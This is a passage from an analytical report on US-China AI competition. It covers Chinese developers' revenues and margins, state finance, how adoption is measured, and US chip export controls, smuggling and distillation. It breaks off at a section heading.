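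The table gives Rhodium's estimates for mid-2026, drawn from 凤凰网 and Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers.

| | Annual recurring revenue | Valuation as a multiple of that revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion | – | – |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | – | – |
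| Z.ai | $1.6 billion | 46 | 26% |
| Moonshot | $1.0 billion | 50 | – |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | – | 18% |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | 163 | 45% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 34 | – |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 21 | 65% |

In October Epoch AI also put the six Chinese companies at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. Both estimates use $40 billion for OpenAI, and using the later press figure of nearly $70 billion would lower the Chinese share to about 8%. But as 张 points out in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to their models. They leave out much of what the two companies gain when AI improves their advertising or shopping services.

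Chinese consumers are about as likely to pay for AI as users elsewhere, but they pay much less. Around 6% of the people who used MiniMax's apps in the first nine months of 2025 paid, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT. A Z.ai chatbot subscription costs about 79 yuan ($12), while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20, and MiniMax's consumer business had a gross margin of only 4.7%. Business customers switch easily when a rival is cheaper, and since most leading Chinese models are open-weight, the rival may be selling the same model. Within three weeks of Z.ai releasing GLM-5.3 Flash in August, 26 competitors were offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Z.ai's own share of the model's use there fell from 88% to 22%.

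Demand for AI may catch up with the number of suppliers sooner than it did for electric vehicles, because an office that automates one task can go on to automate many more, whereas a car buyer purchases one vehicle every several years. Z.ai's annual recurring revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, and Chinese developers have recently been able to raise some prices. Demand has not yet grown enough to produce profits. Z.ai more than doubled its revenue in 2025 but lost almost $700 million, according to Antena 3's *Nici măcar giganţii AI ai Chinei nu-şi dau seama cum să facă*.

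### Beijing's campaign against involution

Since 2025, the Chinese government has been trying to restrain price wars in AI, electric vehicles and other industries, and has called on companies to compete on quality. The national planning agency has told local governments to avoid duplicate investments and has tightened approval for data centres. Officials have also drafted changes to the Pricing Law that would forbid sales below cost, collected pledges of self-discipline from companies, and arranged a few mergers. Leia Wang finds no meaningful results so far.

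A ban on selling below cost would be difficult to apply to AI models, because developers spend most of their money before the first sale. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek, whose low prices have put pressure on its rivals, has a gross margin of perhaps 70% to 80% on access to its V4 models, so it is not selling at a loss if only the cost of serving customers is counted. A regulator would have to decide how much research spending to include in the cost of each token, and any answer would favour some companies over others.

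The government also has reasons not to try very hard to limit price cuts. Investors lose money when model prices collapse, but factories, hospitals and offices get cheap AI, and widespread use is the purpose of Beijing's AI Plus plan. Officials with adoption targets have little reason to protect developers' profit margins.

### Why cheap and usable products win

Low margins make it hard to recover the cost of a very large model. A developer with Anthropic's gross margin of 65% needs about $1.5 billion of sales to recover each $1 billion spent on research and training. With Z.ai's margin of 26%, it needs about $3.8 billion. Z.ai also has far lower sales. At the rates in the table, it has about $0.4 billion a year left after paying to serve its customers, while Anthropic has about $42 billion.

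A better model would command a higher price, but probably not for long. Completing a task costs $0.04 to $0.50 with a Chinese model and $2 to $4 with Claude, according to Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026). A Chinese developer that spends heavily to move ahead and then tries to charge Claude's prices must persuade customers who have several good alternatives at a tenth of the cost. The same effort would bring a more certain return if it made the model cheaper to run, because the developer would still save money on each answer after competitors caught up.

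Local governments also push AI firms toward industrial uses. Hangzhou pays a developer 1 million yuan for publishing a model's weights and 5 million yuan for products that manufacturers and heavy industry can use. Officials can show visitors a steelworks that runs on AI more easily than they can show them a model's slightly higher score on a mathematics test.

Selling tailored systems to these officials is hard to scale. Z.ai earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by installing models on customers' computers, and government bodies and state-owned companies were among the main buyers. The margin was a healthy 48.8%, but each installation needed its own engineers, so costs rose with sales. Z.ai deliberately cut this work to 13.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026 and moved to selling standard access online, where margins are lower but growth is easier.

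### Private money for frontier research

Some Chinese companies do not fit this picture. DeepSeek began as a side project of High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by Liang Wenfeng, and at first refused all outside money. It had no local officials to satisfy and no buy-back deadline to meet. It still uses more than 70% of its computing power for training rather than serving customers, which suggests that selling low-priced answers is not its main interest. Fortune (2026) reports that Meituan, a food-delivery platform, has trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and says it used only Chinese chips.

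Private investors have also become much more willing to bet on Chinese AI start-ups. The leading ones raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. One listed developer, with revenue of just $106 million the year before, was at times worth more than 1 trillion Hong Kong dollars ($128 billion). That valuation makes sense only as a bet that the developer will escape the price war over cheap tokens and build a very large business, much like the bets that American investors make. But the developer's shares fell by 40% in two days when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July.

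Rhodium expects Chinese spending on AI infrastructure to more than double this year and to pass $193 billion in 2027, with much of it coming from Alibaba, ByteDance and other large companies that can afford both to sell products cheaply and to fund frontier research. So state finance and price competition push Chinese developers towards efficiency and practical use without keeping them away from the frontier. This pressure should be stronger on start-ups that need to show revenue before their next funding round than on companies with a rich parent.

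### Whether state direction helps or wastes money

The best argument for state direction is that it could correct a market failure. Private investors spend less on AI than would be good for the country, because a company that develops a better model captures only part of the benefit, while its customers and competitors gain too. A commentary in Caixin Global argues that the American stock market bubble happens to correct this by supplying money that cautious investors would withhold. China's stock market is not as prone to bubbles, so on this argument the state must supply the money or China risks falling permanently behind.

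American Affairs adds that some tasks need a planner. Since 2022 Beijing has been building a network that sends computing work from coastal cities to inland provinces with cheap power, which requires data centres, cables and electricity to be available in the same places at about the same time. In the United States, separate companies and regulators handle these, and approval for a large project can take up to a decade. On this view, even the 400 electric-vehicle companies that closed had some value, because they helped build the suppliers and skills that the survivors now use.

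Critics reply that money was not the only thing missing. Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* argues that the state can pay for a data centre but cannot create demand for its services, and the half-empty data centres of 2023 and 2024 support this. Competition among provinces also scatters resources. Guizhou's more than fifty data centres together have about as much AI computing power as 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of what the American company xAI has at a single site in Memphis. Chips spread around a province are of little use for training one very large model. The money also has other uses, and Wright (2026), in *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay*, argues that China's banks and public finances are becoming steadily less effective at producing growth.

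The two sides partly judge state spending by different measures. Much of it has been a poor investment, and the electric-vehicle record suggests that most of the companies it supports will fail. But it has at least once built an industry quickly and given the public cheap products on a very large scale, though nobody knows how far carmakers would have got with half the subsidy. The case for state finance is strongest in power supply, chip factories and data centres, where demand is easier to foresee and private investors may not wait long enough for returns. It is weakest in choosing among AI developers, since the best Chinese laboratories grew mainly on private money, and DeepSeek did so by keeping the state at a distance.

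That distance is shrinking as private money gets harder to find. The STAR 50, an index of leading companies on the Shanghai board where DeepSeek plans to list, has fallen 43% since the end of July, according to a New York Times report in United Daily News. Wright told the newspaper that limited finance could hold Chinese AI back more than the chip shortage in the long run. In June, DeepSeek was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by the state's National AI Fund. According to Lin, DeepSeek preferred state-backed investors because they could give it access to computing power as well as cash.

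## Which economy puts AI to use faster

Chinese officials want AI in factories, hospitals and offices, and many foreign observers believe this is happening. Asia Times wrote in June 2026 that "America is building AI; China is deploying it." Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the researcher Selina Xu credit China with "a real edge" in spreading and commercialising technology, in DT Next's *DeepSeek, Temu, TikTok, China tech starting to pull ahead*. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who specialises in China, told a conference in October that the country was many steps ahead. A *Foreign Affairs* article of November 2026, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian, argues instead that the United States has a decisive lead. The two sides disagree about facts, but they also use "adoption" to mean very different amounts of use.

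### Trying, using and reorganising

An adoption rate is the share of a population, such as all working-age adults or all companies above a certain size, that used a particular technology in a particular period.

Suppose a country has 100 companies with 100 employees each. In 80 companies, someone has tried a chatbot this year. In 40 of those, ten employees use one every week. In five, managers have rebuilt a process around AI, so that software settles routine insurance claims and people handle only the unusual ones. A survey could correctly put adoption at 80%, 40% or 5% of companies, depending on the question. Measured as the share of all employees who use a chatbot weekly, adoption would be 4%.

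Most of the economic gain from AI probably comes from reorganising work around it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told The Wire China that early uses of electricity, such as lighting, mattered less for productivity than the later electrification of factories. A country could therefore lead in AI trials for years without getting much richer from them.

### Ding's diffusion theory

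Ding is the best-known advocate of judging the rivalry by adoption. He divides technological change into invention (the first breakthrough), innovation (its first practical application) and diffusion. Governments tend to focus on the first two. Ding argues that diffusion matters most for a general-purpose technology, because such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and needs changes in other industries before it has its full effect. The country that spreads it most widely gets faster productivity growth over decades, and eventually more power.

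Ding's theory competes with an older one, which holds that countries rise by dominating a few new industries. A country that invents a product earns monopoly profits from exporting it until others learn to make it, and invests those profits in further growth. Under the older theory, a government should support its best laboratories and exporters, whereas under Ding's it should train large numbers of ordinary engineers and connect universities with companies.

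The rise of American manufacturing between 1870 and 1914 is one of his three historical cases. Britain, France and Germany had more advanced science and built very sophisticated machine tools, which cut metal and wood precisely, but the United States used such tools in more industries. These tools made interchangeable parts possible, so the owner of a broken rifle could replace one piece instead of the whole gun. Makers of sewing machines and bicycles adopted the same method.

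In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), Ding attributes the American success to skills. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained plenty, but they focused on theory and had weak ties to industry. In the United States, the Morrill Act funded universities in every state to teach the mechanical arts, and within a few decades the number of universities grew from fewer than 20 to more than a hundred. American industry also agreed on common standards faster than German industry did.

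One objection is that invention and adoption are hard to separate. Ding (2023) himself told the Senate that a state's capacities for the two "can be highly correlated", because the country that pioneers a method has a head start in spreading it. If they usually go together, few historical cases can show which one raised a country's power.

Japan raises a related problem for Ding's theory. He says the country dominated consumer electronics in the late twentieth century but failed to overtake the United States because its companies were slow to adopt computers. He also says that richer countries adopt technology faster, but Japan was already rich, as The Wire China's interviewer pointed out. Ding replied that competition, common standards and skills matter as well as income, and that Japan had too few software engineers. That may well be true, but with three cases and at least four factors,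 the theory can fit almost any outcome, so it is more useful as a list of things to check than as a forecast.

Ding said in 2022 that AI might not affect national productivity growth until four decades after the advances of the 2010s. In an interview in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), he still expected a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades. AI might spread faster than electricity did, because a company can start using a chatbot without rewiring a building. But the slow part of adoption is retraining people and redesigning their work, which has not obviously become faster.

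### What makes a company adopt

A company adopts AI when it expects to save or earn more than the AI will cost, including the cost of disruption. Services make up more of the American economy than of China's, so chatbots and coding assistants can be used for more of the work done in the United States, and higher American wages make each hour they save worth more. China's large manufacturing sector gives it more use for robots and for cameras that inspect products.

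A company's existing software determines how much it has to change to use AI. An American business that rents its accounting or sales software over the internet may receive AI features in the next update, and its records are already digital and in a standard format. A business that keeps records on paper, or on a computer in the back office, must digitise them and then connect its systems before it can add AI.

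China's market for business software is about a tenth the size of America's, according to *China and America are racing to develop the best AI* (2025). Since China's total output is about two-thirds of America's, it spends about 15% as much as America on such software for each dollar of output. Tencent's president, Chi Ping Lau, called the market "not really that vibrant" when explaining why the company's AI sales were smaller than those of its American rivals.

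Ding thinks income explains much of this, because companies in poorer inland provinces have less to spend on subscriptions. He accepts that China adopts some things very quickly. The state can pay for high-speed rail whether or not it makes a profit, and mobile payments spread easily because few people had credit cards to give up. But a subscription to industrial software must pay for itself at each company that buys it.

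The age of the workforce affects factories in particular. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Demographics and Automation* (2022), argue that middle-aged workers do most of the physical work in production. When a population ages, these workers become scarce and more expensive, so companies buy machines to do their jobs and engineers have more reason to design them. They found that countries whose workforces aged faster adopted more robots, and that ageing alone accounted for more than a third of the differences in adoption between countries. They used birth rates from decades earlier to predict ageing, which makes it unlikely that robots, or something else that arrived with them, caused the pattern.

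China's working-age population has been shrinking for over a decade, while immigration has helped replenish America's. Ageing should therefore give Chinese factories a stronger reason than American ones to adopt robots. The research is much less relevant to chatbots, because it is based on a shortage of manual workers, and China has many unemployed graduates who could do office jobs.

### One robot at two wages

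A calculation with invented round numbers shows how much wages matter. Suppose a robot costs *K* to buy and install, including its grippers, safety fence and programming. It lasts ten years, costs *m* a year to maintain and power, and replaces *n* workers. If the factory pays 10% interest, repaying the purchase in equal instalments costs 0.163 × *K* a year. The robot breaks even when a worker costs

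*w* = (0.163 × *K* + *m*) / *n*.

If *K* is $150,000, *m* is $10,000 and the robot replaces one worker on each of two shifts, it costs about $34,400 a year and the break-even wage is about $17,200. If an American factory worker costs $75,000 a year, including benefits, and a Chinese one costs $15,000, the American factory saves about $115,600 a year by using the robot. The Chinese factory would lose about $4,400 a year, so it should keep its workers.

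If the Chinese factory can instead buy a local robot for $60,000 installed, with upkeep of $4,000, the break-even wage falls to about $6,900 and the factory saves $16,200 a year. Expected wage growth would make even the expensive robot worth buying. If Chinese pay rises by 5% a year, the average wage over the robot's life, with later years discounted, is about $18,200.

In 2024 China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation and the United States had 393,700, according to CSIS. But American factories still gain about seven times as much from each robot as Chinese factories do.

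The size of China's manufacturing workforce explains most of the difference. China has roughly 100 million manufacturing workers, against nearly 13 million in the United States. China therefore has about 20 robots per thousand workers and the United States about 30, so the United States, where wages are higher, uses robots more intensively on this measure. The International Federation of Robotics ranked China ahead per worker for 2023, but it counted a much smaller Chinese workforce. China has over three times as many robots per dollar of manufacturing output, because its factories employ far more people to produce the same value.

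New robot installations are harder to explain by size alone. The federation's *World Robotics 2025* reports about 295,000 in China in 2024 and 34,000 in the United States, or about three per thousand factory workers in both countries. Chinese factories are buying robots at about the same rate per worker as American ones, even though they pay perhaps a fifth of the American wage.

Cheaper equipment probably accounts for much of this, since competition among Chinese robot makers and local subsidies both lower prices. China also builds more new factories, and designing a production line around robots costs less than rebuilding an old one. It makes enormous quantities of electronics, batteries and cars, whose production involves many identical movements that a robot can repeat. Some of the demand is political. Liuzhou's city government, for example, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker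 UBTECH to help bring its machines into local car supply chains, according to Harvard D3.

Robot counts are a poor measure of AI adoption, because most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and could do so before the current generation of AI existed. If better models let robots handle unfamiliar objects, China may have an advantage because its factories already have the machines, technicians and suppliers.

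### Beijing's targets

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI Plus plan in August 2025. The plan calls for new intelligent devices and agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with several steps, often by operating other software. The plan also calls for China to enter an AI economy and an AI society by 2035, but it sets no numerical target for that goal.

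The State Council addressed the plan to central ministries and provincial governments, which the national planning agency coordinates. Private companies are not directly required to meet the targets. Ministries and provinces write their own versions and pass them down to cities, state-owned companies and hospitals, where officials hope good results will help their careers.

These officials have a lot of freedom to decide what to count. "Penetration" could refer to people, households, companies or new products. If phones with built-in AI count, people routinely replacing old phones could account for much of the increase. A factory that adds an assistant to its website might count the same as one that reorganises its production. Officials who need a good figure by 2027 will prefer whatever is easy to install and count.

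Independent evidence of results is scarce. Baidu, which sells AI services, says that 81% of Chinese companies already use agents in their core production or management. Baidu very likely counted light use or surveyed companies that were already interested in AI, because otherwise China would have passed the State Council's 2027 target more than a year early.

Usage has grown. ByteDance's Doubao processed 63 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 and 180 trillion in June 2026. But tokens measure computing activity, and a short video can use far more of them than a useful change to a factory schedule. Harvard D3 reports that regulators had registered over 1,177 generative AI services by early 2026, with state-linked organisations behind nearly a quarter. That figure counts the services on offer and doesn't measure how many customers they have.

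A hospital can install AI without being able to make much use of it. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, many Chinese hospitals and government offices bought its models on self-contained machines. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article, the machines stayed largely separate from the institutions' other software. Small hospitals lacked systems to collect the data models needed, and many rural ones still kept patients' records on paper. In the United States, 95% of doctors use electronic records, so a hospital can add AI to a system that its staff already open for every patient.

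### Three surveys and three answers

CSIS set three widely quoted comparisons of AI use side by side. The software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research asked managers about their organisations' use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The consultancy McKinsey asked individuals how they used AI, and Microsoft estimated the share of people who used it at all.

| | Sample | What counts as use | China | United States |
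|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, July 2024 | 1,600 managers worldwide who work on AI or data | Organisation uses generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | 1,491 respondents in 101 countries | Respondent regularly uses AI for work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age population, estimated from software data | Person uses an AI product | 15.4% | 26.3% |

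SAS found that Chinese organisations were much more likely to use AI, but American ones were slightly more likely to have fully implemented it. This would be consistent with Chinese companies being quicker to experiment and American ones being better prepared to go further. The sample may exaggerate adoption in both countries, because a company with a manager for AI strategy is likely to be using AI.

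McKinsey's figures almost certainly refer to people, although CSIS describes them as the share of organisations that apply AI commercially. In Greater China, 25% of respondents used AI only for work and 31% used it both at work and privately, a total of 56% using it at work. In North America the figures were 15% and 42%, a total of 57%. Use at work was therefore nearly equal among McKinsey's respondents, who were mostly business people and not a cross-section of either population.

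Microsoft's figures cover everyone of working age, so they are the better guide to how widely AI had spread. However, Microsoft started with data from its own products and then adjusted for people who use other devices. This method should work best in countries where Microsoft's software is common and the main chatbots are American. In China, most people use AI through Chinese apps on their phones, so the Chinese estimate depends more on the adjustment.

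Microsoft's 15.4% figure is also out of date. It implied about 150 million Chinese users of working age, compared with 58 million Americans. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the monthly users of ByteDance's chatbot alone at about 380 million. That would be 39% of China's working-age population if every user were a different person in that age group. Some are surely children, pensioners or duplicate accounts, but the true share must now be well above 15.4%. American use has grown too, and using a chatbot once a month is only a modest form of adoption.

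The three comparisons indicate that AI use is common in both countries. China has more users in total, but a higher share of Americans used AI, at least in late 2025. The figures do not show how many companies in either country had reorganised their work. In McKinsey's survey, 21% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that at least some workflows had been fundamentally redesigned, but this result covers all the countries surveyed together.

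### Attitudes and job losses

Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution cites a Stanford figure that 84% of Chinese people are optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. He contrasts Beijing's emphasis on improving manufacturing with Silicon Valley laboratories' talk of widespread job losses and possibly many deaths, which has frightened the public.

Personal experience may also play a part, since many Chinese adults have seen new technology arrive together with higher incomes. But people may hesitate to criticise a national priority to a stranger, and online surveys in China miss many older and rural people. The difference between the countries is probably real but smaller than it looks.

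Optimism about AI helps at the start, because employees who like a tool will try it without being told to. It matters less once AI begins to replace workers. Douthat (2026), in *Why China Isn’t Worried A.I. Will Replace Its Workers*, says the two countries' different views of job loss shape the AI race. But China's calm has not been seriously tested. Unemployment there is already high, and the Communist Party fears unrest. Officials can press state-owned companies to keep staff whose work AI has taken over, and a company that keeps paying them saves little by adopting AI.

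American employers can usually dismiss people more easily than Chinese employers can, so they save more from automation, and sooner. But American voters have already backed limits on data centres and could demand limits on layoffs. Beijing has more power to suppress such opposition, but it may also act before opposition appears, and it can stop an industry faster than Congress can. Neither country has shown how much job loss it will accept.

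### The case against a Chinese lead

The *Foreign Affairs* article bases its argument mainly on conditions that help companies adopt AI. On average, American companies use cloud computing more than twice as much as Chinese companies. On a 2022 index of cloud services in 76 countries, the United States ranked 17th and China was in the bottom half. Ding (2024) made a similar case two years before in *The Innovation Fallacy*, calling for more attention to diffusion than to invention. He said in *The Wire China* that China ranked around the top ten on measures of innovation but nearer the 40s on measures of diffusion.

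Connections between universities and industry also favor the United States. Between 2015 and 2019, American researchers published more than twice as many AI papers written jointly by academics and companies as Chinese researchers did. The article also counts 150 universities in the United States and 38 in China with at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference, for 2023–2024. This last comparison is odd evidence for a theory about ordinary skills, because it leaves out the kind of worker Ding himself says matters. His example is Yuan Wenkai, a vocational school graduate who became an expert in automation and runs a warehouse for a logistics company that Alibaba controls.

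Much of this evidence is also old, and it describes readiness for AI without measuring its use. China's missing software could become less of a handicap, because a small company might start with an agent and never buy the older software, just as Chinese consumers skipped credit cards. Alibaba has connected its Qwen app to its shopping, payment and travel services, so a user can order a meal or book a flight in one place. That works because Alibaba owns all the services. Connecting an agent is harder for a manufacturer with incompatible machines and incomplete records. The article also reports that enthusiasm for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in January 2026, faded because of security flaws and disappointing performance.

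Sales are also weak evidence of an American lead. Leading Chinese developers earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, but they charge roughly a tenth as much for a finished task, so the two groups may be selling a similar number of tasks. The figures leave out free use, and they don't show where the customers live, since both countries' developers sell abroad.

The article's criticism of AI Plus is partly convincing. Central targets can direct money to favoured state companies whose products nobody else would choose, and planners cannot know which uses will prove valuable. The article's main example is less persuasive. It warns that local officials might move resources from proven uses such as health care to "global cooperation", one of the plan's priorities, but gives no case of this happening. Targets can also help by making a cautious hospital director invest in the records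 system that every later use of AI will need.

On present evidence, China leads in factory automation and in the number of people who use AI, while the United States is better placed to reorganise office work. The American advantage probably matters more for the next few years, because current models are better at office tasks than at physical ones and American companies pay more for them. That advantage is also less secure, because China's digital systems can improve and robots may become much more capable.

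Qian warns that Americans who believe China is winning often treat "ambitions as achievements" and a few examples as the whole country. AI Plus is easy to misread this way because its percentages are targets but sound like measurements. Even a real Chinese lead in adoption would be a weak reason to hurry the next frontier model. Getting a better model three months early does little for a hospital with paper records or an American factory with nobody to program its robots.

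## Chip controls and open-weight models

The United States restricted AI chips to slow China down. The restrictions have also changed what Chinese developers work on, and some of the results, especially cheap open-weight models, now compete with American products. Chips and open models are therefore a good test of the second premise, that each country's actions lead the other to do more than it had planned.

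### The controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for selling the most advanced AI chips to China, which it would refuse by default. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and DeepSeek trained its best-known early models on one of them, the H800. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those chips too. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls on chipmaking machines. Since then the rules have also covered the very fast memory that AI chips need.

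In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and, for the first time, controlled the weights of some closed models. The American chipmakers' trade association objected that the country quotas covered mainstream products as well as frontier ones (SIA, 2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It also warned companies everywhere that using certain Huawei chips could break American law, according to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*.

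In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The next month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders and may ship at most half as many units to China as to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. CFR's *New AI Chip Export Policy* calls the policy "strategically incoherent and unenforceable". The exporter must also certify that nobody will use the chips for military purposes, but an American company has few ways to check this inside a Chinese data centre.

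Regulators have since approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and other Chinese buyers, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary that favours tighter rules. Fewer may have arrived, because Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying them.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power then. The estimate is uncertain, and part of the evidence is indirect. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion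 of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though customs agencies sometimes classify the same goods differently.

The largest case under investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that handled at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments. The Justice Department is examining whether those chips reached China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress that his company had broken no trade laws.

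Renting chips abroad is simpler than smuggling them into China, and for years it appeared to be legal. The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not say whether this covered a Malaysian data centre that rented its chips to a Chinese customer. Southeast Asian countries soon became leading importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In one case described by 80,000 Hours, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives of training data in each suitcase, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the trained model.

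Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips through their foreign subsidiaries. In May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that such purchases need a licence wherever the subsidiary is (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that this had been the rule since 2023.

In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned operations. They also need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that they know will give a Chinese company a large amount of computing power. Chips already installed abroad can fall under the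 rule if their owner starts renting them to such a customer.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. A Chinese company could therefore rent roughly 760 H200s before the operator needed a licence. If the 300 servers in Malaysia had the usual eight chips each, and those chips were comparable to the H200, their total would be about three times the limit.

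CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* linked the rule's timing to Huang, who had resigned the week before, following revelations of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. He told Congress that he did not believe she was a spy and that he had disclosed no confidential information. Nvidia reinstated him after 11 days. Earlier in November, the company had told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

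The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. The bureau now says that the 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. But it had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service was outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it the power to regulate such rentals. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not yet acted on it.

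### What scarcity does to Chinese developers

Developers with plenty of chips can improve a model by using more of them, but when chips are scarce, halving the computing a model needs is as useful as doubling the supply. One common method is to store the model's weights with fewer bits. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight but half a terabyte at 4 bits, so it fits on about a quarter as many chips, with some loss of accuracy. Chinese developers publish many of their methods, so American developers can apply the same savings to far more hardware.

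The controls also give Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Huawei has brought forward its next training chip by three quarters, to early 2027. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that the chips Huawei makes this year will have about one twenty-fifth of the total computing power of Nvidia's, because they are slower and there are fewer of them. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory, and without foreign memory its output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, according to Epoch AI.

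Beijing steers its AI developers towards Huawei's chips so that Chinese factories gain experience and revenue. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. In the meantime, both governments' policies may leave Chinese developers short of chips.

### Seven times or sixteen times

Estimates of the American advantage in compute vary widely because they measure different things.

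| What the estimate compares | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute capacity | about 7 times | Wang |
| Compute for training AI | about 16 times | Institute for Progress |
| New AI computing power produced | about 50 times | 80,000 Hours |
| Anthropic's compute spending against that of MiniMax and Z.ai together, 2025 | over 10 times | Epoch AI |

The figure of 16 comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls. It refers to training, as ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) makes clear, though some accounts apply it to all AI computing. The last row is from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The ratio is much higher for production than for total capacity because China also uses chips that American companies designed.

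The first two figures could both be right. If the United States has 7 times as much compute in total and 16 times as much for training, it must devote about 2.3 times as large a share to training, for example 50% against 22%. That is plausible for the industry as a whole, because Chinese internet companies need many chips to serve their enormous user bases. DeepSeek is an exception, using most of its chips for training. The analysts may also count smuggled and rented chips differently. The 16-fold gap matters more for how fast new models improve, and the 7-fold gap for how much AI each country can run.

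### How much copying makes up

Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that a 16-fold disadvantage should put China about 13 months behind, but the actual gap is about six and a half months. The Institute for Progress attributes much of the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model millions of questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than discovering by trial and error how to solve the same problems.

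Distillation is often legitimate, and American developers use it to make small versions of their own models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, uses "adversarial distillation" to mean large-scale copying through unauthorised access, such as accounts opened under false identities. Anthropic, which competes with Alibaba, says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. The Chinese government rejects such accusations.

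The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half the gap, and that this is worth as much as four times as many chips. The two statements fit a simple formula in which each doubling of the compute ratio *R* adds the same delay:

lag in months = *k* × log₂ *R*.

A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so a lag of 13 months makes *k* equal to 3.25 months per doubling. Four times as many chips would remove two doublings and halve the lag to 6.5 months. If *R* were 7 instead of 16, the expected lag would be only about 9 months, and there would be much less to attribute to distillation.

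Even with a ratio of 16, half is probably too high, because it would account for the entire difference between 13 months and six and a half and leave nothing for Chinese researchers' own ideas. Kyle Chan told Congress that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese work (he points to China's large presence at the leading AI conferences). Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* similarly argues that distillation shortens the expensive last stage between a strong model and a nearly frontier one, but that the Chinese developer must still build the strong model first.

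### Why electricity is not enough

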